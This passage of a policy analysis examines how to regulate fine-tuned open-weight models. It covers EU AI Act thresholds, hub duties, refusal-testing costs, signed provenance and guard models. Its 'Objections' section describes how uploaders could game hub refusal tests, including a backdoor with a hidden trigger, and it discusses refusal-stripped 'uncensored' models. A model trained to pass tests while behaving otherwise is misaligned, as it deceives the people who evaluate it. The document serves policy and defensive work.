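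### Size and the research exemption

Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 109 Proportionality of monitoring measures by the AI Office*, duties should be proportionate to the type of provider. People who develop or use models for non-professional purposes or scientific research do not need to comply, though the recital encourages them to do so voluntarily. Small firms, including start-ups, should have simplified ways to comply that do not cost too much. A recital helps interpret a law but does not create an exemption by itself, so hobbyists depend on the Commission and the courts reading the Act this way.

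The research exemption depends on the maker's purpose, not the model's later use. A university group that fine-tunes a medical model for a study and publishes the weights is exempt. If a company then sells the model to clinics, patients face the same risk as if the company had trained it, but the group, which knows the most about the training, does not have to give anyone documentation. This seems acceptable if the company has to test the model it downloads, but much less so if the company is also exempt because it is small.

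The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first major amendment of the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the concessions. It defines small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and adds a category of small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME definition (Council of the EU, 2026). The definitions follow earlier Commission recommendations (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Most EU companies are SMEs, according to the Council, so a concession to SMEs is close to a general rule with an exception for large firms.

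ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* lists simplified technical documentation, lighter quality management requirements and capped fines among the benefits for smaller firms. Of these, the lighter quality management requirements matter most to a ten-person start-up with a high-risk product. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* reports that small mid-caps now receive the same treatment under the Act's article on penalties. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that smaller firms get priority if the EU creates its own regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new systems. National authorities have until August 2027 to set up their own sandboxes.

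The amendment does not delay the rules for general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It changes how much a small firm must do once the law covers it, but the one-third rule still determines whether the law covers a fine-tuner as a model provider.

Company size is a sensible basis for setting paperwork requirements, because headcount and revenue are easy to check and roughly indicate how much paperwork a firm can handle. But size is a poor guide to risk, as Williams and colleagues note. A three-person company can serve a chatbot to a million people, while a multinational may fine-tune a model to sort its own invoices. A size-based exemption from testing would exempt the first company but not the second. It would also encourage large companies to move their fine-tuning into small subsidiaries, unless the law counted the parent's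 staff and revenue too.

The usual argument for a size exemption, that small firms can't afford the duty, holds for a full quality management system but not for a $13 refusal test. Exempting small firms from the test would achieve little and lose the information it provides.

### Commerce, open licences and unpaid work

The Act applies to a general-purpose model only once it is placed on the market, meaning that someone first supplies it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A start-up that gives its model away to attract customers is covered. The European Commission also includes models that a company uses only internally, if the internal process is essential to a service it provides or affects people's rights. A hospital supplier would therefore still be covered if it used a fine-tuned model only inside its own software.

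The Commission gives uploading a model to a public hub as an example of placing it on the market. The requirement of a commercial activity and Recital 109 should still exclude a hobbyist who shares a story-writing model for free. The rules are less clear about a hobbyist who takes donations, or an employee who uploads a weekend project that their company later uses.

A separate exemption applies when a provider releases a model without systemic risk under a free and open-source licence. The provider doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and share the model, and the provider publishes the weights, the architecture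 and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.

The exemption strictly limits how providers can make money from a model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the practices that disqualify a model, including free academic use combined with paid commercial use, compulsory support contracts, and hosting the model only on a site that charges for access or shows advertisements. Optional paid extras are allowed, so a provider can sell a premium version of an open model and keep the exemption for the open one. Transactions between microenterprises do not affect the exemption because they do not count as making money from the model.

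These rules don't directly affect most fine-tuners, because most never become providers of the model. But if a law used the same commercial threshold for testing duties, it would cover companies whose customers could be hurt by bad advice and exempt nearly everyone who shares models for free. Covering those companies would be good. Whether the exemption would be good depends on what people share, since free uploads include thousands of harmless experiments as well as models whose makers deliberately stopped them from refusing requests.

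Requiring openness does not compensate for this. The Commission justifies the documentation exemption partly by arguing that open models are already transparent. But even with published weights, someone would have to run the model to find out how often it refuses, and the required information on limitations may repeat the original developer's description without any new test.

According to Slater, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital components, largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It also creates a lighter regime for certain organisations, called open-source software stewards. This regime could be a useful model for a non-profit that maintains a widely used derivative without selling it. Such a group has more capacity than a hobbyist but no paying customers, so neither a complete exemption nor full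 product duties would suit it.

Colorado has followed California in exempting openly licensed operating systems and applications from its age-checking law. According to Slater, California's revision also clarified that the law covers complete consumer products, not the software components built into them. A law on derivative models that made the same distinction would miss fine-tuning published as a small add-on file. Low-rank training produces such a file, and many people publish only that file for others to combine with the base model. It resembles a component in size and form, but it contains the entire change in the model's behaviour, including any loss of refusals.

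A commercial threshold is moderately easy to get around. A company can publish a model free under an open licence and charge for optional services, or let a volunteer upload it. But most start-ups make their money by selling the product and would have to give up that income to stay outside the law.

### Counting users and downloads

The argument for a reach threshold is that a model with a million users can hurt more people than one with ten. Parts of EU law already depend on reach. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes a significant impact on the EU market due to a model's reach. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, using criteria in an annex that include the number of users. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built into very large online platforms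 and search engines, which the EU identifies by their number of users.

These rules count the users of a platform or a very influential model, whose company can be asked for the number. A fine-tuned model often has no such company. Someone who downloads the weights might run them for a single afternoon or for a hospital with thousands of patients, and the uploader sees one download in either case. Automated systems also inflate the count by downloading the same model repeatedly, while copies on other sites are left out of it. A download total is therefore a rough guide to a model's popularity but gives little indication of how many people read its answers.

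Timing is a harder problem, because most of a fine-tuner's useful choices come before release, when the download count is zero. If a hobbyist's model becomes popular six months later, a duty that begins at 100,000 downloads would take effect after most of the copies had been downloaded. The hobbyist could still help later users by testing the model, publishing the result and uploading a corrected version, but could not meet a duty to repair the copies already in circulation.

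A download threshold is also easy to avoid. An uploader could publish the same weights under five names, or replace a model with a new version whenever its download count neared the limit. The threshold would cover harmless models too, such as a very popular one for summarising meetings. That may be tolerable if the duty is a $13 test, but not if it is registration or an outside audit.

Companies sometimes set a reach threshold in private licences, requiring a separate agreement once a product exceeds a set number of monthly users. The European Commission does not consider a licence with such a limit open source. A fine-tuner who modifies a model under such a licence probably has to pass the limit on, and so could not claim the open-source exemption for the derivative, even if it were small and free.

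### The three-question test

Williams and colleagues classify compute, size, commerce and reach as specific criteria, which give a clear answer but may match the risk poorly. General criteria, such as having reason to believe that a change is dangerous, fit the purpose better and need fewer updates as techniques change, but it is less clear whom they cover. Williams and colleagues propose three questions that combine both kinds.

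The first question is whether the law already regulates the original model. If it doesn't, the fine-tuner has no duties. The second is whether the fine-tuner significantly altered the model's safeguards, on purpose or knowingly. If so, the fine-tuner must register and show that the risk is acceptable or under control. If not, the third question is whether the fine-tuner has other reasons to believe the modification could have created an unacceptable risk. If so, the same duties apply.

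The three researchers give regulators some signs to look for when applying the third question. One is an explicit warning from the original developer that the modification could be too dangerous. Another is that the modified model is much more capable than the original at tasks in high-risk fields. A third is that the modification used a lot of compute, which they suggest could initially mean 10% of the amount that brings an original model under the law. If that amount were the EU's systemic-risk line of 10²⁵ FLOP, the start-up's run above would fall about 1.4 million times short. Because compute is only one possible sign, falling short of the figure would not exempt someone who had another reason for concern.

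They also suggest an exemption for cases where the original developer has shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even with its safeguards removed. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is close to what this would require. Based on that test, a regulator might decide not to pursue someone who strips refusals from gpt-oss. But the test covered biology and hacking, so it would not support exempting a derivative used for fraud or harassment.

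The answer to the first question depends heavily on which models the law regulates. If it covers every model above the EU's approximate 10²³ FLOP line for general-purpose models, then most models that small fine-tuners start from are probably covered. Only one of the eight examples in the European Commission's annex, which have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, falls clearly below that line. If the law covers only models with systemic risk, nearly all hobbyists and start-ups are exempt at the first question, including those who deliberately strip a small model's refusals. Exempting them is reasonable where weapons are concerned, because small models lack dangerous knowledge, but less so for fraud or harassment, which require no rare knowledge.

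The test tracks risk better than any single threshold because it is based directly on safeguards and danger. It also exempts people who make ordinary changes, and it is hard to game by splitting runs or setting up subsidiaries. But it is harder to apply. A regulator can check a company's revenue quickly, but would need test results, messages or a model description that advertises the fact to show that a fine-tuner knew the safeguards had weakened. Fine-tuners can therefore improve their legal position by never testing their models. Williams and colleagues accept that the test leaves some judgement to the fine-tuner, but consider that flexibility necessary because modifications vary so much and the techniques change quickly.

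Warnings from original developers could distort the answer to the third question. If every developer's documentation included a standard line saying that fine-tuning may weaken refusals and create unacceptable risk, every fine-tuner would have been warned and none would be exempt. Developers would have a reason to include such a line, since it could shift responsibility to others. Regulators would have to count only warnings about particular modifications, ideally backed by the developer's own results, such as a statement that full fine-tuning on everyday instructions removed most refusals in its tests.

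### A hobbyist, a hospital start-up and an "uncensored" model

Three invented cases show how the thresholds apply. A hobbyist fine-tunes an eight-billion-parameter open-weight model to write stories and uploads it for free. A ten-person start-up fine-tunes the same model on clinical notes and sells it to three hospitals, where it drafts summaries for doctors. An anonymous uploader removes the model's refusals, advertises it as "uncensored", and gives it away. The table assumes that the law regulates the base model and that the reach threshold is 100,000 downloads.

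| Threshold | Hobbyist | Hospital start-up | "Uncensored" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the original compute | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Size and non-professional use | Exempt | Covered, with lighter duties | Exempt |
| Commercial activity | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| 100,000 downloads | Exempt unless the model becomes popular | Exempt | Covered if popular |
| Three questions | Exempt unless the hobbyist knows that refusals have weakened | Probably exempt | Covered |

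The compute threshold treats all three alike, although their risks differ widely. Every threshold exempts the hobbyist in the ordinary case, which is probably right for registration and paperwork. But the hobbyist's model may still answer many more harmful requests than the original, and no one will know unless someone tests it. The three-question test might not exempt a hobbyist who deliberately weakened the model's refusals to write darker fiction. Whether that hobbyist should have to register with an authority depends on how far the change went. Because the test requires a significant alteration, it could still exempt a model that will write a murder scene but refuses to explain a real poisoning.

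The start-up shows the limits of the other approaches. Its model will have few downloads, because three hospitals need one copy each, but its answers could affect thousands of patients. Its makers did not knowingly weaken anything. Under the third question, a regulator might argue that the model is much more capable in a high-risk field, but Williams and colleagues are concerned with unacceptable risks, and a slightly better medical summariser seems unlikely to pose one. A test based on commercial activity would cover the start-up without the regulator having to settle this.

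Product rules may also cover the start-up, whatever the fine-tuning threshold. If its software counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the AI Act's high-risk duties will generally apply from 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500, a system already on the market by then falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a start-up that sells its product earlier could stay outside the high-risk rules until it makes such a change. Fine-tuning the model again might count, which would give the start-up a reason to avoid retraining even when a newer base model would be safer for patients. If the software only tidies up a doctor's prose, it may not be high-risk, and the start-up's main reason to test would be its liability if something goes wrong.

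The "uncensored" model is the easiest case for the three-question test, because its description shows that its maker altered the safeguards on purpose. The maker's small size, lack of revenue and negligible compute do not affect the result. A reach threshold would cover the model only after many people had downloaded it. But an anonymous maker would probably ignore the duties, so they would matter mainly for makers a regulator can identify.

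A specific ban can sometimes do this more simply. The Omnibus prohibits AI systems for generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, and breaches of the Act's prohibitions can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban depends on what a system does, so small makers are not exempt. It would cover someone who fine-tuned an image generator for that purpose and put it in an app. It is less certain whether it would cover someone who uploads only the weights, because the Act distinguishes a model from the system built around it. A text model that has merely stopped refusing would usually fall outside the ban.

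## What model hubs can require of uploaders

Anonymous uploaders can ignore their legal duties, but they still need somewhere to put their models, and most fine-tuners who want an audience use one of a few websites. Hugging Face is the largest, with over three million models and 18 million developers, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Civitai specialises in image models, and GitHub mainly hosts code. A regulator can easily reach Hugging Face even when it cannot find a hobbyist in another country.

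Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call such places chokepoints. They mapped the links between about 9,700 organisations that make, supply or use AI, and warn that a few firms controlling the flow of models or chips can set the terms for everyone who depends on them. Regulators can use that power, but the firms have it whether or not a regulator is involved.

Australia has regulated fine-tuners through a hub. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, compares sites like Hugging Face to app stores and calls them gatekeepers. In late 2025 it reported that Australians had downloaded models from such sites and used them to make child sexual abuse material, including images of real children. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms to require every account holder to reduce the risk of an uploaded model producing such material or pro-terror content.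 If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does not act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

### What the sites require now

Hugging Face now requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" before they publish anything, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks websites' terms. The policy also bans sexual content made without explicit consent, any sexual content involving minors, and terrorist content. Hugging Face can remove models that break the rules or close the uploader's account. A chat model whose only change is that it no longer refuses requests doesn't obviously fall under any of these bans, which may be why thousands of these "abliterated" models remain on the site.

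Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also lists a reporting tool, descriptions of the site's most-downloaded models and a "Not For All Audiences" tag for violent or sexual material. The company scans files for malware, although Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that the company still tells users in its documentation to be careful about running code from the site.

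| Measure | How it works | Help with weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The uploader describes the model | Only if the uploader tested it and reports the result |
| Link to the base model | The uploader names the model they started from | Shows which model to compare it with |
| Gated download | The uploader can make users share contact details or wait for approval | Limits who gets the model, but only if the uploader chooses it |
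| Malware scan | The site checks the files automatically | None |
| Audience tag | The uploader marks violent or sexual material | Little |
| Report | A user flags the model | Only if the user has tested it |

Nearly all of these measures depend on the uploader or on other users. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model's page opens a public discussion. That is reasonable for a broken file, but it could discourage a woman who finds a model built to imitate her from reporting it.

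In 2024 Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, only if there was evidence of misuse. Under pressure from payment companies, it later banned models that imitate real people. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, making sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

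### How well the rules work

In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design*, an investigation of Hugging Face's Spaces, which are web pages where visitors can run a model without installing it. The researchers gave nine of the most popular image-editing models an artificial photograph of a woman and a one-line request to undress her. Seven complied. The researchers also had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces across 14 kinds of task. About 3% of these Spaces checked their output, and none filtered users' requests, according to Kurfürst's *Modely na Hugging Face svlékají ženy i děti bez jejich souhlasu* (2026).

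The researchers measured demand with image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 requests, of which 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual ones targeted a minor. Visitors to these few decoy pages may not be typical of Hugging Face's users, and the source-code check could also have missed protections inside the models. But neither problem is enough to explain the large gap between the written policy and the tools.

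Hugging Face can act quickly when others report a problem. In October 2026 the security firm Aikido told it about 42 phishing pages on Spaces, and within two weeks none was publicly working. Yet 23 had been online for over a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands*. When journalists sent Hugging Face links to models built to make pornography of celebrities, it removed only some, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

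The AI Forensics findings prompted officials to ask for checks before publication. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's commissioner for children referred Hugging Face to the European Commission and two French authorities. In the United States, Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked in a letter what review a tool had to pass before it became public.

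### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

The rules for uploaders have not changed so far. ConductAtlas recorded no changes to Hugging Face's content policy between 22 August and 21 October, which includes the announcement of the sale to Nvidia. In December, a Hugging Face manager told Clubic (*Après l'attaque par des agents IA*) that the sale changes nothing for users. *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal* (Hale, 2026) reports that Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to models from every developer and to improve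 its safety and model evaluation. If Nvidia keeps the second promise, it might pay for automatic tests of uploads, but it has not published a plan for them.

### Models as content and as tools

Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, explain why a hub can't moderate models the way a video site moderates videos. A model can contain illegal or offensive material because it may reproduce its training data. It is also a tool, and the harm it does depends on who uses it. A moderator can watch a video and decide whether to allow it, but can judge a model only by running it on the inputs they think to try.

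In 2022 a YouTuber fine-tuned an open language model on posts from a section of the forum 4chan known for racist abuse, let it post there, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face first restricted access and then blocked downloads. It had no settled rule for such models and had to decide in public, under pressure from critics on both sides.

Gorwa and Veale studied Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai and found four developing practices: licences, restrictions on access and use, automated moderation, and open discussion of policy. They consider all four useful but limited. In 2023, they described a regulatory vacuum around the hubs. Governments have since introduced some rules on sexual images and terrorism, but hardly any on chatbots that accidentally stop refusing harmful requests.

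### What it would cost to test every upload

A hub could give every new chat model a refusal test and compare the result with the base model's. The site's growth gives a rough estimate of how many models are uploaded. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counted 1.86 million models in August 2025, and Kurfürst gives 2.9 million for July 2026, an increase of nearly 3,000 a day. The true number of uploads is higher because some models disappear from the site, but many uploads are image or speech models that don't need this test.

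The $13 test described earlier covers two models. A hub could test each base model once and reuse the result, so it would pay only about $6.70 per upload for the full 2,000 prompts, or about $0.67 for a short test of 200. Reusing results saves a lot when most new derivatives come from one family, as they now do with Qwen. Having a person read 5% of the answers from the full test adds about $420.

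| Scheme | Cost per upload | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Short test for all | $0.67 | $0.7 million |
| Full test for all | $6.70 | $7 million |
| Full test for all, with a person reading 5% of the answers | $427 | $444 million |
| Staged testing | $5.50 on average | $5.8 million |

Staged testing gives every upload the short test, sends a share *f* of them to the full test, and has a person check a smaller share *g*. For *N* uploads the cost is

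$$C = N\,(c_{\text{short}} + f\,c_{\text{full}} + g\,c_{\text{person}})$$

The table assumes that *f* is 10% and *g* is 1%. Three quarters of the money then pays people to read answers from about 10,000 models. The total is less than 0.05% of the $12.93 billion Nvidia agreed to pay for the company. It excludes the cost of the engineers who would run the system, and it assumes small models, which cost less to run than large ones. A company of this size could afford several times the total, but Civitai or a volunteer-run site might not be able to.

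False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. With 200 prompts, a derivative that is exactly as safe as its base will score more than about four points worse roughly one time in 40. Across a million uploads a year, that would wrongly flag about 26,000 models. Retesting those models with fresh prompts would reduce the number to about 650, so the hub should publish a warning only if a model also fails the second test.

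### Labels and signed records of origin

A useful label would give the results for both the fine-tuned model and its base model, such as "answers 45% of harmful test requests; its base model answers 6%". As with the generic-drug rule, the comparison should be with the original developer's release. The hub would not need to call the model unsafe. A hobbyist who had fine-tuned a story-writing model would learn how its responses to harmful requests had changed, which most hobbyists never check, and a start-up looking for a model to build on would know to avoid it.

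The hub therefore has to know which model the uploader started from. At present it mostly relies on what the uploader writes. A signed record would be harder to fake. The uploader's software runs the weights through a hash function *H*, which turns any file into a short code that changes completely if a single number in the file changes. The uploader then signs the codes with a private key *k*:

$$r = \text{Sign}_k\big(H(W_{\text{derivative}}),\ H(W_{\text{parent}}),\ \text{description of the training}\big)$$

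Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the uploader signed, and the hub can look up the parent model's identifying code among the models it hosts. If every uploader in a chain signs their file and gives the parent's code, the hub can trace a derivative back to the original release.

A signature proves only who made a claim, so an uploader could sign a record naming official Qwen weights as the parent after starting from an uncensored copy. The hub could catch some of these false records by comparing the uploaded weights with the official ones, since low-rank training leaves most weights unchanged. If the training software created the record automatically, honest hobbyists would have little extra work.

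Hubs could also ask more of uploaders whose models become popular. Hugging Face treats its most-downloaded models differently by writing descriptions for them, although download counts are a poor guide to how many people a model reaches. A hub could enforce stricter terms without removing models, for instance by no longer recommending a popular chat model until its maker publishes a test result or accepts the hub's own result.

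Hub requirements don't cover a company that never uploads its model. The start-up that sells a clinical model to three hospitals could do so without using a hub, though it might upload the model privately for testing.

### EU hosting rules, and two bans

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material that a user uploads if it doesn't know about the material and removes it promptly once it does. Hosts must provide a way to report illegal content and explain removals to the uploader. Larger platforms must also handle complaints. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face's users can take a dispute to a certified outside body.

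The heaviest duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, including assessing and reducing systemic risks, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million developers worldwide, which suggests that it falls below this threshold, although the Act counts visitors as well as account holders. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, criticises the Act because it applies only after the harm is done, relies on victims to report it and sets no fixed deadline for removal. The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours.

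The Act is poorly suited to models with weakened refusals. A chat model that answers more harmful questions than its parent is not illegal, so a report doesn't oblige the hub to remove it. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store. An EU law requiring hubs to test every upload might conflict with that rule, unless lawmakers wrote an exception. Hubs can still test voluntarily. A host doesn't lose its protection simply by looking for illegal content in good faith, but it must act on any it finds.

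The EU's December 2026 ban on AI systems that make child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images probably affects Spaces more than downloads, because a Space is a complete system. The Space's builder is the most obvious target. Hugging Face runs the Space on its own machines, so a regulator might argue that the company shares responsibility, but the AI Act leaves the hosting protection in place. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover misuse of open-weight models too, and want hosts to have due-diligence duties. The European Commission said in July that it was examining the AI Forensics findings under both laws (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

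Williams and colleagues describe a proposed British offence covering models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. It would not cover a general image model that somebody could misuse. A hub can't test for an optimised model by generating the images, because making them is a crime, so it has to rely on file names, descriptions, training data and reports. These checks are still worth doing, since the models that journalists found were often labelled with their purpose.

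### Objections to stricter hubs

**Hubs cannot judge a model without considering its use.** 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* notes that a model that imitates an actress produces sexual images only if someone asks for them. GitHub judges a project in context, including how its maker has configured and marketed it. This is sensible for removals, where the hub has to decide what a model is for. A refusal label doesn't need that decision, because it shows how the model behaved on a fixed set of questions and leaves users to decide whether that matters. A school will care that a model answers more questions about poisons, though a novelist may not.

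**Uploaders can game the tests.** Someone could train a model to refuse exactly the questions in a public test, which a hub could counter by keeping part of the test secret and changing it regularly. Someone could also publish a safe version and replace it after the hub has tested it. Attaching each label to the hash of the tested file would counter this, since any new file would need a new test. A backdoor that responds only to a hidden trigger would still get through. These problems matter less when fine-tuners damage safety by accident, because they gain nothing by cheating, or when people strip refusals on purpose, because they generally advertise it.

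**Strict hubs drive uploads elsewhere.** After Civitai banned models of real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, and an archive site linked each old Civitai page to its copies, 404 Media found. But Hugging Face is the largest and most accessible hub in the world, and its own policy bans sexual content made without consent. If it had enforced that policy strictly, the copies would have had to go somewhere harder to find. eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia* defends this approach as adding friction, which may stop a schoolboy even if it doesn't stop a determined criminal. Requiring labels should drive away fewer models than bans do, because an uploader can label a model and keep it where it is.

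**Letting hubs reject models gives private companies power over research.** Safety researchers sometimes need deliberately unsafe models, as the RESTA repair method does, and a crude rule would remove those along with the abusive ones. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, calls the site necessarily permissive. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* explains that allowing only verified members to publish would make it harder for independent researchers and amateurs to take part. Nvidia's ownership would add a conflict of interest, since the company would be judging models made by its customers and competitors.

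This objection is strongest against bans, identity checks and secret criteria. Requiring hubs to publish their test methods, give reasons for each decision and allow outside appeals would limit their discretion, and the EU already requires some of this for removals. Hubs should also let researchers mark models as deliberately unsafe, and restrict downloads of those models instead of deleting them. If Nvidia's staff ran the tests on Qwen derivatives, Alibaba might reasonably ask for another organisation to run them too, and a public body could do this with the same files.

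## Shared tools and public testing services

Every team that checks a fine-tuned chat model needs much the same things: a set of harmful questions, software to put them to the model, and a way to grade the answers. A public body or charity could make these once and give them to everyone, including fine-tuners who never upload to a hub. A small team required to test its model would then pay only to use the tools.

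Suppose the tools cost *F* to make and each team spends *v* using them. A team working alone pays *F* + *v*. If *n* teams share the tools, the cost per team is

$$\frac{F}{n} + v$$

Writing 12,000 test questions at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or $50,000 at $50 an hour. Split among 1,000 teams, that is $50 each. Sharing does not reduce *v*, which is mostly staff time, so a team using free tools still has work to do.

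### Open testing software

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is free software for testing language models. It can run long conversations, let the model use tools, and have a second model grade the answers. The institute also offers Inspect Evals, a library of more than 200 ready-made tests. An engineer can install the library with one command and start a test with another. The tested model can be a commercial one, a download from Hugging Face, or one running on the engineer's own machine.

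The UK AI Security Institute founded the Inspect Evals library in 2024 with two other organisations, but Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains it. The latest version came out on 23 November 2026 and is still in beta (UK AI Security Institute, *Inspect Evals*, 2026).

According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*, the repository's maintainers favour adding tests that challenge the most advanced models, and they prefer multi-step tasks to simple questions and answers. Small fine-tuners are therefore not the main audience. A tutoring company, for example, mostly needs simple questions and answers to check whether a small model still refuses harmful requests.

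### A common set of questions

AILuminate, a test set from the industry benchmarking non-profit MLCommons, suits fine-tuners better. MLCommons' *Technical Users* warns people who tune models that tuning can make a safe model less safe, and it offers the test as a way to measure the change. The test has more than 24,000 questions in each language, half of them secret. MLCommons offers four versions.

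| Version | Questions | Who grades the answers | Can the team publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, free to download | An open model such as Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, on request | An open model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private grader | No |
| Official | 12,000, secret | MLCommons' private grader | Yes |

The official test works only on a model that MLCommons can reach online, so a hobbyist who runs a model at home would have to rent hosting first. In February 2026, MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) announced an addition for businesses, with private tests that developers can run before release and a risk label that non-specialists can read. The label is the part most likely to persuade a small firm's customers. The addition appears to be paid, but the announcement gave no price. KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm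 back the programme.

### Guard models instead of retraining

If a model refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, its team can use a guard model to check each question and answer without changing the original model's weights. Several good guard models are now free. The non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) collects them and offers Coop, a free program for human review of flagged content. ROOST launched in Paris in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer*.

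The French company Mistral released Shieldstral, one of the newest guard models, in August 2026. Ponak explains in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that a team using the model supplies some context, the text to check, and one yes-or-no question, such as whether the text promotes violence. The model returns the probability that the answer is yes, and the team decides how high that must be to block the text. The team can change a rule by editing a sentence. Each rule needs its own question, so checking both sides of an exchange against ten rules takes 20 runs. With three billion parameters, the model fits on one consumer graphics card.

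Mistral reports an average score of 84.9% on text safety tests, using the measure

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *P* is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and *R* is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. If both are about 85%, the guard misses about 15% of harmful texts. The low-rank Llama model that Guo and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmless examples answered 44.8% of harmful requests. With a guard that stopped 85% of those answers, users would still get answers to about 6.7% of harmful requests, close to the original model's 6.2%. If Mistral's figures hold for this model's answers, the guard would work about as well as a successful repair.

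The same score can hide many false alarms. On a test where half the texts are harmful, a guard that scores 85% on both measures also flags 15% of the harmless texts. At that rate, a tutoring service that handles 10,000 messages a day, ten of them harmful, would block about 1,500 harmless messages to stop eight or nine harmful ones. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more harmful messages through, so a team has to test the guard on its own customers' messages before relying on it.

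Ponak adds that a guard may apply the judgement it learned in training instead of the team's rules, and that Shieldstral does better with detailed rules than short ones. Guards are also poorly suited to preventing wrong answers. To stop a pharmacy chatbot from approving ibuprofen with warfarin, the guard would have to classify the combination as dangerous, which a small general-purpose classifier may not do.

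### Sandboxes, testers and computing time

Singapore has gone furthest in offering testing as a public service. Its AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit wholly owned by the government's media and technology regulator, IMDA. The foundation gives away a testing toolkit called Moonshot and a step-by-step guide to five common risks, including harmful content and made-up facts. It also runs a sandbox that pairs companies with specialist testers. According to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, guidance and introductions are free, but the testers may charge for their work, and the foundation was working towards paying part of those fees. The results stay private, and the company gets no certificate.

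The sandbox tests finished applications but not the models underneath them, so it suits a start-up with a product but excludes a hobbyist who only uploads weights. Applicants must also add something new to what the foundation already knows, so a customer-service chatbot similar to those already tested might be rejected. By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). One was a chatbot that gives children emotional support. That month Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit testers, which should help small firms identify competent ones.

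The EU's sandboxes, which national authorities have until August 2027 to set up, are at an earlier stage. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), by ACT, a trade association for small developers, welcomes the priority that small firms would get in an EU-wide sandbox, provided the sandbox is accessible. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (July 2026) describes the programme as stalling and treats the opening of any working sandbox outside Spain as a sign to watch for. It is a brief trend scan, not a full count of sandboxes, but no better count has appeared. Even a working sandbox would mainly help a firm with a high-risk product find out what its regulator expects.

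The signatories of Microsoft's open letter want subsidised computing time for start-ups. This would make little difference to the cost of a refusal test, since generating the answers accounts for $5 of the $13. The subsidy would help more with agent benchmarks, where eight rounds could take a third of a university group's annual budget.

### One start-up's check from start to finish

Suppose a ten-person tutoring company has fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on homework questions. The table shows what the company could do with these tools and where it would still need money or expertise.

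| Step | What the company does | Money | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | Sets up Inspect and downloads the AILuminate demo questions | None | An engineer who knows Python |
| Choose tests | Adds 2,137 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 100 of its own about pupils | None | A teacher or child-protection specialist |
| Run | Puts every question to the original and fine-tuned models with the same settings | About $5 | The same engineer |
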